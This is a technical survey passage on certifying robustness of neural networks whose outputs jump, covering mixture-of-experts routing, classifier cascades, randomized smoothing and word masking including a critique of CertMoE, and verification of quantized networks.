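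The comparison with the dense model has two weaknesses. First, V-MoE needs 12.4 billion operations per image, compared with 8.9 billion for the dense model, and a larger dense model with 17.9 billion roughly matched V-MoE. Second, the attacks followed the gradient, which describes how the output changes under the current selection of experts but not how far it jumps past the next tie. Puigcerver and colleagues also tried attacking the training penalty that balances the load across experts, but this had no extra effect. An attack that searched for ties between experts with very different outputs might do more damage.

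This is consistent with the collapses in reinforcement learning. Image classification needs only the top label, and most jumps are too small to change it. In Ma and colleagues' data, the average effect was also small, although the route changed for almost every token. Rare large discrepancies, repeated over many updates, caused the collapses.

### Gates that fade experts in and out

A router can avoid the jump by letting an expert enter or leave only when its weight is zero. SmoothSMoE, the method that Tran Huu and colleagues propose, does this by adding experts that narrowly miss the selection. Let t be the k-th highest score. An unselected expert with score z takes part if z is above t − ε, and its share in the softmax is multiplied by

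uᵃ / (uᵃ + (1 − u)ᵇ), with u = (z − t + ε)/ε,

where a and b are positive constants. The factor is 0 when the score is ε below t and rises to 1 at the tie.

If a = b = 1, the factor equals u. With ε = 0.1, k = 2 and scores of 1.85, 1.00 and 0.95, the third expert has u = 0.5, and the three weights are 0.61, 0.26 and 0.12. If the third score rises to 1.00, the weights become 0.54, 0.23 and 0.23. The tied experts now have equal weights, so it doesn't matter which one the router counts as selected. If the third score continues to rise, the second expert's weight falls gradually to zero. The boundary t causes no jump either, because the k-th highest score is a continuous function of the scores.

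Tran Huu and colleagues tested this on a small image model with 32 experts, using the same weights with and without smoothing. As they moved two inputs on either side of a boundary closer together, the difference between the outputs vanished only with smoothing.

The drawback is that more experts have to run near a tie. During training, an extra penalty adjusts ε until each token uses an average of k + 0.5 experts, which is 25% more work for the experts when k = 2. The method lowered a language model's test perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 35.5 to 34.4 on Wikipedia articles. Other gains were smaller. For example, the average score of a vision-language model with 5.6 billion parameters rose from 54.5 to 55.1.

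Most of the improvement seems to come from easier training. When Tran Huu and colleagues phased out the smoothing before the end of training, the final model used exactly two experts per token and still reached a perplexity of 34.6. Its output still jumps where router scores tie. Smoothing also did not reduce the language model's relative sensitivity to changes in the text. On a deliberately altered version, perplexity rose by 24% for the original model and by 25% for the smoothed one.

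ReMoE, a 2025 design, passes each expert's score through a ReLU and uses the result as the gate weight, without comparing the experts with each other. An expert switches off when its score falls to zero, where its weight is also zero, so the output has a kink there instead of a jump. The number of active experts can vary from token to token, and a training penalty keeps it low. According to Tran Huu and colleagues, such a router has to be trained from scratch, with an initial phase that needs almost as much computation as training a dense model. In their experiments, its perplexity was 35.4, only slightly better than that of ordinary top-k routing.

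Soft MoE removes the selection by giving each expert weighted mixtures of all the tokens. Tran Huu and colleagues point out that this doesn't suit models that generate text one token at a time, because the output for a token would depend on tokens that don't exist yet. Soft MoE can still process images, and its accuracy averaged 65.7% on five image classification benchmarks, against 66.8% for a top-k model and 67.4% for the smoothed version.

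Removing the jump does not guarantee a useful Lipschitz constant. In the example with a jump of 0.6, SmoothSMoE spreads roughly the same change over the inputs where the difference between the two scores lies between −ε and ε. If the difference changes by 2 per unit of input, these inputs span an interval of width ε, so the output changes at an average rate of about 0.6/ε. This is about 6 for ε = 0.1 and about 600 for ε = 0.001.

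Puigcerver and colleagues derive the corresponding rate for a softmax gate that always runs both of two experts. If p is the weight of the first, the gate contributes

p · (1 − p) · ‖E₁(x) − E₂(x)‖ · ‖w₁ − w₂‖

to the rate of change for experts with a single output, in addition to the changes in the experts themselves. At a tie, p = 1/2 and the first two factors equal 1/4. With outputs 2 apart and router weights that differ by a vector of length 20, the gate contributes 10. Doubling the router's weights doubles this rate without moving the tie, and in the limit the gate becomes a hard switch again. The certified radius shrinks in proportion, so a network with a continuous but very steep gate is hardly easier to certify by its margin than one that jumps.

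## Certifying models that switch between sub-networks

When the input decides which sub-network runs, a proof that every sub-network is robust does not prove that the whole model is. The verifier must also show either that the selection stays the same throughout the input region, so that only one sub-network matters, or that all the selections that occur there lead to the same answer. This is hard for mixture-of-experts models because they select experts for each token in each layer, but even a model with only two sub-networks can fail to be robust when both of them are.

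### Cascades of certified classifiers

A cascade runs several certified classifiers in a fixed order and returns the answer and certificate of the first one that can certify its own answer for a radius ε. If none can, the cascade returns the last classifier's answer without a certificate. Combining classifiers with different strengths is meant to certify more inputs than any one of them could alone. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves that the cascade's certificate is unsound even if the certificates of all its members are sound.

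An example with a one-dimensional input x and ε = 0.1 shows why. Classifier A returns "stop sign" below zero and "speed limit" from zero upwards, so it can certify every input more than 0.1 away from zero. Classifier B always returns "speed limit" and can certify every input. At x = −0.05, A has no certificate, so the cascade returns B's label, "speed limit". At x = −0.11, A has a certificate, so the cascade returns A's label, "stop sign". The two inputs are 0.06 apart, which is less than ε, yet the cascade certifies a different label for each.

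B's certificate is correct for B, but at −0.11 the cascade no longer uses B. This cascade issues a certificate for every input on the line, and by the bisection argument, those certificates cannot all be correct for a classifier that uses two labels.

Mangal and colleagues turned this flaw into an attack. It searches the ball around an input for a point where some member certifies a different label and all the members before it fail to certify theirs. If the search targets the last member, that member only has to predict a different label, not certify it, because it also answers by default. They attacked cascades of two to seven classifiers published by Wong and colleagues in 2018 and trained on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The table shows five of the fifteen results. All columns except "certificates broken" give shares of the test images.

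| Dataset, norm and radius | Best member, certified accuracy | Cascade, claimed certified accuracy | Certificates broken | Cascade, accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, maximum, 0.1 | 95.5% | 96.3% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| MNIST, maximum, 0.3 | 56.2% | 65.4% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| MNIST, Euclidean, 1.58 | 44.0% | 74.5% | 52.0% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10, maximum, 2/255 | 52.7% | 64.9% | 10.5% | 58.2% |
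| CIFAR-10, Euclidean, 36/255 | 50.3% | 58.7% | 2.7% | 57.2% |

In the first row, the attack found a counterexample for 88.7% of the images that the cascade had classified correctly and certified. The attack reduced accuracy to 11.2%, although the cascade's certificates implied 96.3% (the paper's abstract gives 97%). The cascade's best member alone would have guaranteed 95.5%.

According to Mangal and colleagues, the accuracy under attack is almost always lower than the certified accuracy of the best member. In their results, this is true of only seven of the fifteen cascades, all seven on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 cascades may still be less robust than they appear, because a better attack could find more counterexamples. To save time, the attack mostly used the logits instead of recomputing the certificates. On one MNIST cascade, a slower version that recomputed them lowered the accuracy from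 7.7% to 4.9%.

### Certifying the selector

Certifying the selection too can repair the cascade. If the selector provably makes the same choice within a distance r₁, and the chosen classifier provably gives the same label within r₂, the whole model gives the same label within the smaller of the two distances. In the example, the cascade switches between A and B at −0.1. At x = −0.05, the selection is stable only for changes smaller than 0.05, so the certified radius is 0.05 instead of 0.1.

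*Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) uses this rule in a model called ACES. Its selector chooses between a robust classifier and a more accurate ordinary network. If it provably chooses the robust classifier, the model returns that classifier's label with the smaller of the two radii. If it provably chooses the ordinary network, the model returns a label without a certificate. If neither choice is certain, the model returns a label only when both classifiers agree.

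In tests on ImageNet photographs, the ordinary network was 83.4% accurate but certified none of the images. The robust classifier was only 57.2% accurate, but it certified a correct label at radius 1 for 42.2% of the images. ACES was 80.0% accurate and certified 28.2% by using the robust classifier only where its predicted probabilities strongly favoured a few classes.

Another option is to combine the answers of all the classifiers, so that there is no selection to certify. Mangal and colleagues propose a weighted vote. Members with a certificate cannot change their label within ε, but in the worst case all the others switch to the same rival. The result is therefore safe if the certified votes for the winner outweigh the certified votes for any rival plus all the uncertified votes. With three equal members, two certified votes for the same label are enough. If each member certifies half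 of the inputs, the vote can certify 75% of them, provided that exactly two members certify each of those inputs and agree on its label. However, Mangal and colleagues found such gains hard to achieve on realistic data.

In *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) mix the predicted probabilities of an ordinary network and a robust one. If the robust network has a weight of 0.75, the ordinary network can favour another label by at most 0.25 in the mixture, so the predicted label cannot change as long as the robust network's own lead in probability stays above 0.25/0.75, or 1/3. This certificate requires a fixed weight. Bai and colleagues also trained a network to adjust the weight to each input, and reached 85.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 38.7% under a standard set of attacks, though the second figure is a test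 result without a guarantee.

### Why a vote over noisy copies changes slowly

Randomized smoothing is averaging by majority vote. It returns the model's most frequent label over many noisy copies of the input, so it needs no information about which part of the model answers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for Gaussian noise. If the winning label has probability p > 1/2 under noise with standard deviation σ, the vote cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

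R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. For p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, R is about 0.64.

The guarantee holds even if the model's output jumps, because moving the input only moves the centre of the noise. Two Gaussian distributions with nearby centres give nearly the same probability to any set of points, however jagged the set is. The vote falls fastest if the model's decision boundary is a plane at right angles to the movement. If the plane is at distance t from the input, the winning label has probability Φ(t/σ). A vote of 0.9 therefore means the plane is 1.28σ away, and the vote is tied when the input reaches it. With a boundary of any other shape, the input must move at least as far before the vote is tied.

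This argument never uses the structure of the model. It could be a mixture-of-experts network that takes a different route for every noisy copy.

In practice, the certifier can't compute p exactly, so it counts the labels of many noisy copies and calculates a lower bound on p that is correct with high probability. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong. ACES smooths both its selector and its robust classifier and gives each half of the permitted failure probability. Cohen and colleagues certified a correct label at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of ImageNet images.

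### Hiding words

Gaussian noise doesn't suit text, where an attacker replaces whole words. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) developed a suitable alternative for images, hiding most of the pixels at random. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied this method to words in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* and called it RanMASK.

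Suppose that a text has n words, and each copy shows s of them and replaces the rest with a mask symbol. If an attacker changes d words, the probability that a copy shows at least one of them is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words out of n. A copy that hides all the changed words is identical before and after the attack, so the classifier gives it the same label. The share of votes for any label can therefore change by at most Δ, and a label with a share above 1/2 + Δ is certain to keep its majority.

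If a text has 20 words and each copy shows two, one changed word appears in 10% of the copies, so a vote above 0.6 is enough to certify the prediction. With four changed words, the share of copies containing at least one of them (Δ) is 0.37, and the vote must exceed 0.87. With six, Δ is 0.52, so even a unanimous vote cannot certify the prediction.

Zeng and colleagues tighten the bound from Δ to βΔ, where β is the probability that the classifier returns the winning label for a copy of the original text that shows at least one of the words to be changed. The winning label can lose only the votes of copies that already have it, so its vote falls by at most βΔ. The bound is correct, but β depends on which words the attacker chooses. Zeng and colleagues estimate β for randomly chosen words, find that it is close to p, and use p instead. *MaskPure* (2024), a later variant that fills in the hidden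 words, uses the same approximation.

An attacker, however, looks for the most influential word. Suppose a text has ten words and each copy shows four, so Δ = 0.4 for one changed word. The classifier returns "positive" for every copy that shows the word "love" and for about three quarters of the copies that hide it, so the vote for "positive" is about 0.40 + 0.45 = 0.85. With β = 0.85, the bound allows this vote to fall by at most 0.34, to 0.51, so the certifier declares the text safe. But replacing "love" with a word that always makes the classifier return "negative" removes the full 0.40, and "positive" loses with 0.45. The correct β for this word is 1. The certificate can fail in this way even if the classifier has no experts.

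With the correct β, p − βΔ is the share of the vote that comes from copies hiding every changed word, so it can't exceed 1 − Δ. To guarantee a majority, enough words must be hidden that more than half of the copies hide all the changed ones.

### CertMoE

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertMoE*, apply word masking to mixture-of-experts language models. In two such models, they found that changing the input altered the selected experts for more than half of the tokens. They argue that the usual certificates are unreliable for this reason, since the attacked text may run through a different network from the one that the certifier examined. Their method therefore certifies the routing first:

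1. For each masked copy of the text and each layer, the certifier counts how many tokens select each expert, and records the K most used experts. K is the number of experts that the router selects per token. Over many copies, this gives the probability that each expert is among the K most used. The Z experts with the highest probabilities form a pool.
2. It checks that changing up to d words cannot bring an expert from outside the pool into the top K. As each probability changes by at most βΔ, the experts in the top K must lead every expert outside the pool by more than 2βΔ. This is the gap rule for top-k selection, with a wider gap because the top K may change within the pool.
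3. It restricts each layer to its pool. For every token, the router still computes its scores and selects K experts, but only from the pool. The certifier then applies word masking to the restricted network's label, with a constant γ in the role of β.
4. The certified radius is the smallest number of words certified for any layer or for the label. If each of L layers has a failure probability of at most α, and the label has one of at most δ, the probability that anything fails is at most Lα + δ. This union bound holds even if the failures are related.

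Wang and colleagues set Lα and δ to 0.05 each, for a total of 0.10. They tested three models on 100 texts from each of two datasets. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and AG News contains news items on four topics. They hid 20% of the words in each copy, and used 100 copies for each prediction and 500 for each statistical bound.

The experiments compared CertMoE with two existing methods, RanMASK and SelfDenoise. *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024) describes SelfDenoise, which has a language model fill in the hidden words, or deletes the mask symbols if more than 60% are hidden. Three standard attack programs then searched for ways to change each certified label without changing more words than the certificate allowed. A certificate counts as violated if any program succeeded. The table gives the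 results on SST-2, with CertMoE added in the columns marked "after".

| Model | Method | Certified before | Certified after | Violated before | Violated after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | RanMASK | 94% | 64% | 33.0% | 6.3% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | SelfDenoise | 96% | 42% | 38.5% | 11.9% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | RanMASK | 89% | 44% | 39.3% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | SelfDenoise | 86% | 22% | 39.1% | 0% |
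| Phi-3.5-MoE | RanMASK | 94% | 38% | 36.2% | 0% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | SelfDenoise | 90% | 31% | 35.6% | 0% |

Violations fell sharply, but so did the number of certified texts. When Wang and colleagues required the set of experts to stay exactly the same, they could not certify any texts. Computing a certificate also took about twice as long as with RanMASK alone.

The samples are small, so even if the attacks break none of 22 certificates, the true violation rate could be almost 13% at the 95% confidence level. On AG News, RanMASK's violation rates fell from 8–30% to 0–6%. With SelfDenoise on the Qwen model, the rate barely changed, from 17.9% to 17.3%, and stayed above the permitted 10%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the rewritten words add variation that has little to do with routing.

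CertMoE discards texts selectively. In the first row of the table, the number of violated certificates fell from 31 to 4, while the number that survived the attacks fell only from 63 to 60. Unstable routing may therefore be a useful sign that a label is easy to change.

### Does routing cause the violations?

Wang and colleagues' explanation does not fit the masking proof. A mixture-of-experts model is still a single fixed function from texts to labels. A masked copy that hides all the changed words is identical before and after the attack, so the router selects the same experts for it. With β = 1, the bound therefore holds for any model, with or without experts. Their explanation does apply to a verifier that computes bounds along a single route and ignores the others.

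The violations could instead come from hiding too few words. With 20% of the words hidden, any one changed word remains visible in about 80% of the copies, so at most about 20% of the copies are certain to keep their label. The condition Zeng and colleagues state cannot be met at this rate, yet RanMASK certified 89% to 94% of the SST-2 texts.

A counting error in RanMASK may explain this. The published procedure starts at zero changed words, counts upwards and returns the first number that fails the test, which is one too many. Any correctly classified text with a clear majority therefore gets a radius of at least one word. Zeng and colleagues report a median radius of one word in their own results on SST-2, with only 20% of the words hidden. *MaskPure* reports the same on AG News with only 10% hidden. If Wang and colleagues used this procedure, many of RanMASK's certificates had no valid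 proof.

One of their counterexamples fits this explanation. An attack replaced "honest" with "franco" in the sentence "it is one of the most honest films ever made about hollywood". Each copy shows nine of the twelve words, so three quarters of the copies contain the replacement. That is too many for any masking argument to guarantee the label, even for a model without experts.

For one changed word, CertMoE requires the winning label's lead to exceed 2γΔ, or about 1.6γ. A lead can't be larger than 1, so this condition fails for γ = 1. It also fails if γ is close to the label's share of the vote, as in RanMASK's approximation. The routing condition has the same form. CertMoE must therefore use smaller estimates or count words differently to produce its certificates. Wang and colleagues give the details of their estimates only in supplementary material.

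Random sampling can also produce violations. Levine and Feizi point out that a certificate covers the true vote, which may differ from the result of a finite sample. If a label's true share is 0.55, it gets fewer than 50 of 100 sampled votes about 13% of the time. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts would then have about a 76% chance of seeing the label lose at least once, even if the attack had no effect on the true vote.

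Testing a dense model in the same way would help to separate these causes, but all three models in the paper's main experiments use experts. Zeng and colleagues did attack a dense model, RoBERTa, with 30% of the words hidden, and one attack that Wang and colleagues also use succeeded on 86% of the SST-2 texts. Voting over masked copies can therefore be fragile even without routing, although this figure doesn't show how many of the attacks stayed within the certified radius.

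The size of the expert pool also matters in a way that a sound certificate cannot explain. Wang and colleagues varied it for the Qwen model, which has 60 experts per layer, using RanMASK on SST-2:

| Experts in the pool | Certified | Violated |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 64% | 6.3% |
| 24 | 69% | 44.9% |
| 36 | 84% | 48.2% |
| 48 | 93% | 40.9% |

RanMASK alone had a violation rate of 33.0%, so the larger pools did worse than no routing check. Wang and colleagues explain that a large pool constrains the routing less and leaves more possible selections. But the third step is meant to cover all the selections within the pool. If it did, a larger pool might make certificates harder to obtain, but not less reliable. Between 12 and 24 experts, the number of certified texts rose by only five, while violations rose from 4 to 31.

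### What the expert pool leaves out

The pool is based on how often the whole text uses each expert, but the router selects experts separately for each token. Suppose the router selects one expert per token and, in every masked copy, most tokens in some layer use expert 1, a few use expert 2 and one uses expert 3. Expert 1 is always the most used, so a pool of two experts easily passes the containment test. But the pool has to leave out expert 2 or expert 3, so at least one token is routed to an expert outside the pool.

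Wang and colleagues state that, if containment holds in every layer, the restricted network produces the same output as the original. In this example, the outputs can differ even on unaltered text. With 12 of 60 experts in the pool and four experts per token, a sentence of 20 words probably uses some experts outside the pool in many layers. The restricted network then has to replace them, which can change the label. A valid proof would have to show that every expert selected by any token, in any masked copy of any permitted text, belongs to the pool, which is much harder than proving containment of the most used experts.

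The attacks may not reveal this problem. Wang and colleagues count a violation when an attack changes the vote that the certification method uses. If that vote comes from the restricted network, a low violation rate shows that the restricted network is hard to attack, but not that the original model is.

Even perfect containment for every token would certify only the vote over masked copies of the text. The original model processes the full text once and can return a different label from the one that wins the vote. The certificate therefore protects only users who receive the result of the vote, and it does not support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the original model returns the certified label for the attacked text.

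The vote can be certified without expert pools by smoothing the whole model with β = 1 and hiding more words. If each copy of a 20-word sentence shows only four words, a vote above 0.7 is safe against one changed word, and a vote above 0.87 against two. However, hiding more words lowers accuracy. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, accuracy on SST-2 fell from 92.4% with 20% of the words hidden to 81.4% with 80% hidden. With 90% hidden, it was 49.6%, no better than guessing between two labels.

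## Quantization: verifying networks rounded to a grid

A router switches between a few large sub-networks, so one switch can change the output a lot. Quantization can add far more jumps, but each one is small. A fully quantized network stores its weights and intermediate results as integers. With F fractional bits, the integer n stands for n/2ᶠ, so the quantization step is 1/2ᶠ. In an example from *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a paper on verifying such networks, 1.2345 is stored with two fractional bits as the integer 5, which stands for 1.25.

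The jumps come from rounding values that depend on the input, such as neuron outputs. Rounding only the weights keeps the network continuous, because it happens once, before the network is used, and just changes the weights slightly.

### What survives of continuity

Let Q(u) be the multiple of the step s that is nearest to u. The graph of Q is a staircase, flat around each grid point, with a jump of s halfway to the next. Like any function with a jump, Q has no Lipschitz constant. But rounding moves each value by at most s/2, so

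|Q(u) − Q(v)| ≤ |u − v| + s.

This is a Lipschitz bound with a fixed allowance of one step. The allowance doesn't shrink as u and v approach each other, so it matters most for tiny changes. The inequality also holds for rounding towards zero, even though that can move a single value by almost a full step, because two values of the same sign move in the same direction and two of opposite sign move closer together.

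For a vector with n entries, the allowance in Euclidean length grows to √n · s, or 8s for 64 entries. Each format also has a limited range. With four bits, two of them fractional and one for the sign, the largest number is 1.75, so a value of 3 becomes 1.75. This clipping has Lipschitz constant 1, so it preserves the inequality, but the error is 1.25 instead of at most half a step. The error bounds below assume that all values fit within the format's range.

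### How rounding errors add up

Suppose that layer i has the Lipschitz constant L_i in exact arithmetic, and that its quantized version differs from it by at most e_i on the same input. Let E_i be the largest possible difference between the two networks after i layers. The quantized layer receives an input that is already off by up to E_{i−1}. The exact layer would stretch this error by at most L_i, and rounding adds up to e_i more, so

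E_i ≤ L_i · E_{i−1} + e_i.

Applying this repeatedly multiplies each layer's rounding error by the constants of all later layers. For three layers,

E = e₁ · L₂ · L₃ + e₂ · L₃ + e₃.

If every constant is 2 and every error is 0.01, the total is 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.07. Ten such layers give 0.01 · (2¹⁰ − 1) = 10.23. If the constants were all 1, as in the networks designed for margin certificates, ten layers would give only 0.1.

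These totals are worst cases, and real errors partly cancel. In Zhang and colleagues' small example network, the exact scores for one input are 0.499 and 0.640. With four fractional bits they are 0.500 and 0.625, so the first score is off by less than 0.001 and the second by 0.015, although a single rounding can cause an error of up to 0.031.

If the reference is the original network, the error e_i also has to cover the rounding of the weights. Changing a weight matrix from W to W′ changes the layer's output by up to ‖W′ − W‖ · ‖z‖, where z is the layer's input. This bound can be large. In the six-bit format of the QVIP experiments, each weight can be off by 1/64 and each input can be as large as 3.94, so the bound for a layer with 64 inputs and 32 outputs is about 22. A verifier can avoid this term by comparing the quantized network with a real-valued one that has the same rounded weights.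 Only the rounding of intermediate results then contributes to E.

### Carrying a certificate over

Let F be the real-valued network and G the quantized one, with ‖G(z) − F(z)‖ ≤ E for every input z in the region. To compare G(x) with G(x + δ), go from G(x) to F(x), from there to F(x + δ), and then to G(x + δ). These steps have lengths of at most E, L·ε and E, if δ is no longer than ε. The quantized logits therefore move by at most L·ε + 2E in total. As with argmax, the gap between two logits shrinks by at most √2 times this length. The class is certain to stay the same if the quantized network's margin satisfies

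m > √2 · (L·ε + 2E).

If the verifier knows the real-valued network's margin at x, it can start from F(x) and skip one step, so a margin of √2 · (L·ε + E) is enough.

The three layers above have a combined constant of 8 and a total error of 0.07. For a radius of 0.05, the quantized margin must exceed √2 · (0.4 + 0.14), or about 0.76. Without rounding, a margin of about 0.57 would be enough.

The bound cannot certify any positive radius when the margin is at most 2√2 · E. That threshold is 0.20 for the three layers and about 29 for the ten layers with constant 2. Adding fractional bits helps because each one halves the step, but scaling up the logits does not, because it scales up the error too.

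Low-bit formats can make it impossible to certify any input. Consider a network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons and ten outputs, where every layer's values are rounded to six bits in steps of 1/16. The rounding errors of the three layers are at most 0.25, 0.18 and 0.10. If the second and third layers each have a Lipschitz constant of 2, E is 1.45 and the margin must exceed 4.1. But six-bit scores span a range of only 3.94, so no margin can be large enough. With ten bits over the same range, the steps are 16 times smaller and the threshold falls to 0.26.

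A solver can also search for the largest effect rounding can actually have, instead of multiplying worst cases. *Robustness of Neural Networks to Parameter Quantization* (Murthy, Das and Islam, 2019) uses a solver to calculate how far rounded weights can shift a network's confidence in a class. The networks in the paper were more robust to rounding with ReLU than with linear activations.

### More bits can make a decision less robust

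In 2020, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner showed in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* that a decision can be robust with two fractional bits but not with three. Part of their example network computes a constant by multiplying 1/2 by 3/2, subtracting the result from 1 and multiplying by 3/2 again. The network rounds towards zero after each step.

| Fractional bits | 1/2 · 3/2 | Subtracted from 1 | Multiplied by 3/2 |
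|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 (rounded from 3/4) | 1/2 | 1/2 (rounded from 3/4) |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 (rounded from 3/8) |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 |

One bit gives a result that is too high, two bits give one that is too low, and three bits give the exact value. Multiplied by 8, these results are 4, 2 and 3. The multiplied result is the score of the first class, and the input is the score of the second class.

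At the input 3/2, the first class wins in all three versions. If an attacker can change the input by up to 1, the second score can rise to 5/2. The first score is 2 with two bits and 3 or 4 in the other versions, so the decision is robust with one or three bits but not with two. At the input 9/2, the second class wins in all three versions. If the attacker can change the input by up to 2, the second score can fall to 5/2, so only the two-bit version is robust.

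The transfer condition correctly fails for two bits. At 3/2 the exact scores are 3 and 1.5. The attacker and rounding can each reduce this lead of 1.5 by 1, for a total of 2. Rounding to the nearest grid point can also cause this behaviour. For example, 5/16 becomes 1/2 with one fractional bit, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three.

Giacobbe and colleagues also looked for such cases in an MNIST digit classifier with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and ten outputs. They trained it in floating point and then rounded it. For each test image, they allowed every pixel to change by one or two of its 256 grey levels, and compared an exact analysis of the quantized network with a proof for the real-valued one. The results cover the 244 images for which every analysis finished.

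| Bits | Correct | Correct and robust | Only the real-valued network is robust | Only the quantized network is robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 69.7% | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 91.8% | 86.5% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 94.3% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 95.5% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Most of the failed transfers that make up the 25% at six bits seem to be plain misclassifications, which ordinary testing would reveal. The six-bit network misclassified 26.6% of the images without any attack, and only 3.7% were classified correctly but open to attack. At nine and ten bits, 0.4% is a single image. Still, the disagreements went both ways at every precision, and some images were robust with seven bits but not with nine or ten.

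Counterexamples do not always transfer either. When both the real-valued and the ten-bit network could be attacked, 20% of the attacks found on the real-valued network failed on the ten-bit one. Attacking the quantized network directly with a gradient method worked at ten bits. At seven bits, 13.5% of all images were not robust, and the method missed attacks on 1.6% of the images. Rounding produces a step function, which is flat almost everywhere, so its true gradient gives such a method no direction to follow.

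Rounding can also have effects that don't show up in accuracy. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores on a scale from 0 to 100, and calculated how much the prediction could change if only the student's gender changed. The limit was 15 points with ten bits, 17 with seven and 22 with six, while the average error on test data stayed between 4.1 and 4.6.

The way a network is trained may also matter. Zhang and colleagues trained networks with the rounding already in place. One design was almost as accurate with four bits (96.8%) as with six (97.1%), but the average largest radius at which its decisions were robust rose from 5 grey levels with four bits to 9 with six. These averages cover only the images for which the calculation finished, 59 out of 100 with four bits and 68 out of 100 with six. An average can rise even if some individual decisions become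 less robust.

### Solving for the bits

If no error bound is good enough, a verifier can analyse the integer computation itself. For ACAS Xu, Bak and Tran rounded the aircraft's state and then listed the inputs, but this is impossible for images. Even if each of 784 pixels can take only three values, there are about 10³⁷⁴ combinations.

Giacobbe and colleagues instead translate the network into a formula over bit vectors, which are integers with a fixed number of binary digits. For each neuron, the formula describes what the hardware does:

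1. It multiplies the integer inputs by the integer weights and adds the products.
2. It shifts the sum to the right by F binary places, which discards the extra fractional bits. This is the rounding.
3. It adds the bias and limits the result to the range from zero to a fixed maximum.

Two more conditions require the input to lie within the chosen radius and another class to score highest. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying such a formula, either finds an attack or proves that none exists. The formula encodes the rounding exactly, so the answer needs no error allowance. With one-bit numbers, the whole network reduces to true-or-false variables, which an ordinary propositional logic solver can handle.

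The order of the additions greatly affected the run time. Hardware adds the products one by one to a running total. Giacobbe and colleagues instead split each sum into halves repeatedly, which gives the same result because the formula allows enough digits to prevent overflow. With six bits, this reduced the median time per image from 3 hours 25 minutes to 18 minutes. The times for seven to ten bits were about 1.5, 3.7, 5.6 and 9 hours, while the original order exceeded the 16-hour limit at each of these precisions. A convolutional network with 2,238 neurons took a median of 3 hours 39 minutes with six bits, and verification did not finish for any image with seven or more.

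In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) simplify the formulas before solving them. They first compute a lower and an upper bound for every neuron. If a neuron's sum is certain to be negative, its output is zero and the formula needs no case distinction. They also use as few bits as the bounds allow and reuse products, for example by computing 6x as 3x shifted left by one bit.

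On a six-bit MNIST network, the new method proved or refuted robustness for every image at a radius of one grey level, compared with 93% for the older formula with the same solver. At a radius of four, the new method settled 56% of images and the older formula 1%. The median time over the solved images fell from 2,798 seconds to 5. Almost all of the gain came from the bounds and the simplified case distinctions. Without the simplified case distinctions, the share of images solved across all radii fell from 81% to 23%. Dropping either of the other two ideas lowered it by less than one percentage point.

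### Integer programming

QVIP replaces bit vectors with integer linear programming, which searches for whole numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. A rounded neuron has a finite number of output levels, so QVIP gives each level a variable that is 0 or 1. Suppose that a neuron can output y = 0, 1, 2 or 3, and let z be its value before rounding. The constraints are

v₀ + v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 1,

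y = v₁ + 2v₂ + 3v₃,

0.5v₁ + 1.5v₂ + 2.5v₃ − M·v₀ ≤ z < 0.5v₀ + 1.5v₁ + 2.5v₂ + M·v₃,

where M is a number larger than any possible |z|. Exactly one of the four variables is 1. If it is v₂, the constraints say that y = 2 and that z lies between 1.5 and 2.5. This is a case split over the steps of the staircase, written as inequalities. Six bits allow up to 64 levels per neuron, so QVIP also computes bounds first and leaves out the levels that a neuron cannot reach.

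Zhang and colleagues compared QVIP with the improved bit-vector method on six-bit networks, allowing two hours per image and a single processor thread. The last column gives the total times for the images that both methods solved.

| Hidden neurons | Radius | Solved with bit vectors | Solved by QVIP | Time, bit vectors / QVIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 15 s / 0.6 s |
| 64 | 4 | 54.6% | 100% | 4,800 s / 11 s |
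| 100 | 1 | 83.7% | 100% | 3,074 s / 54 s |
| 100 | 4 | 0% | 80.8% | – |
| 64 and 32 | 1 | 42% | 98% | 20,383 s / 11 s |
| 64 and 32 | 4 | 0% | 20.4% | – |

The first network comes from Henzinger and colleagues, who report hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, whereas Zhang and colleagues list only the layer of 64. The smaller description may be correct, because the table shows that the bit-vector method did far worse on a network that does have both layers. If so, the problem behind the earlier results was easier than it appears.

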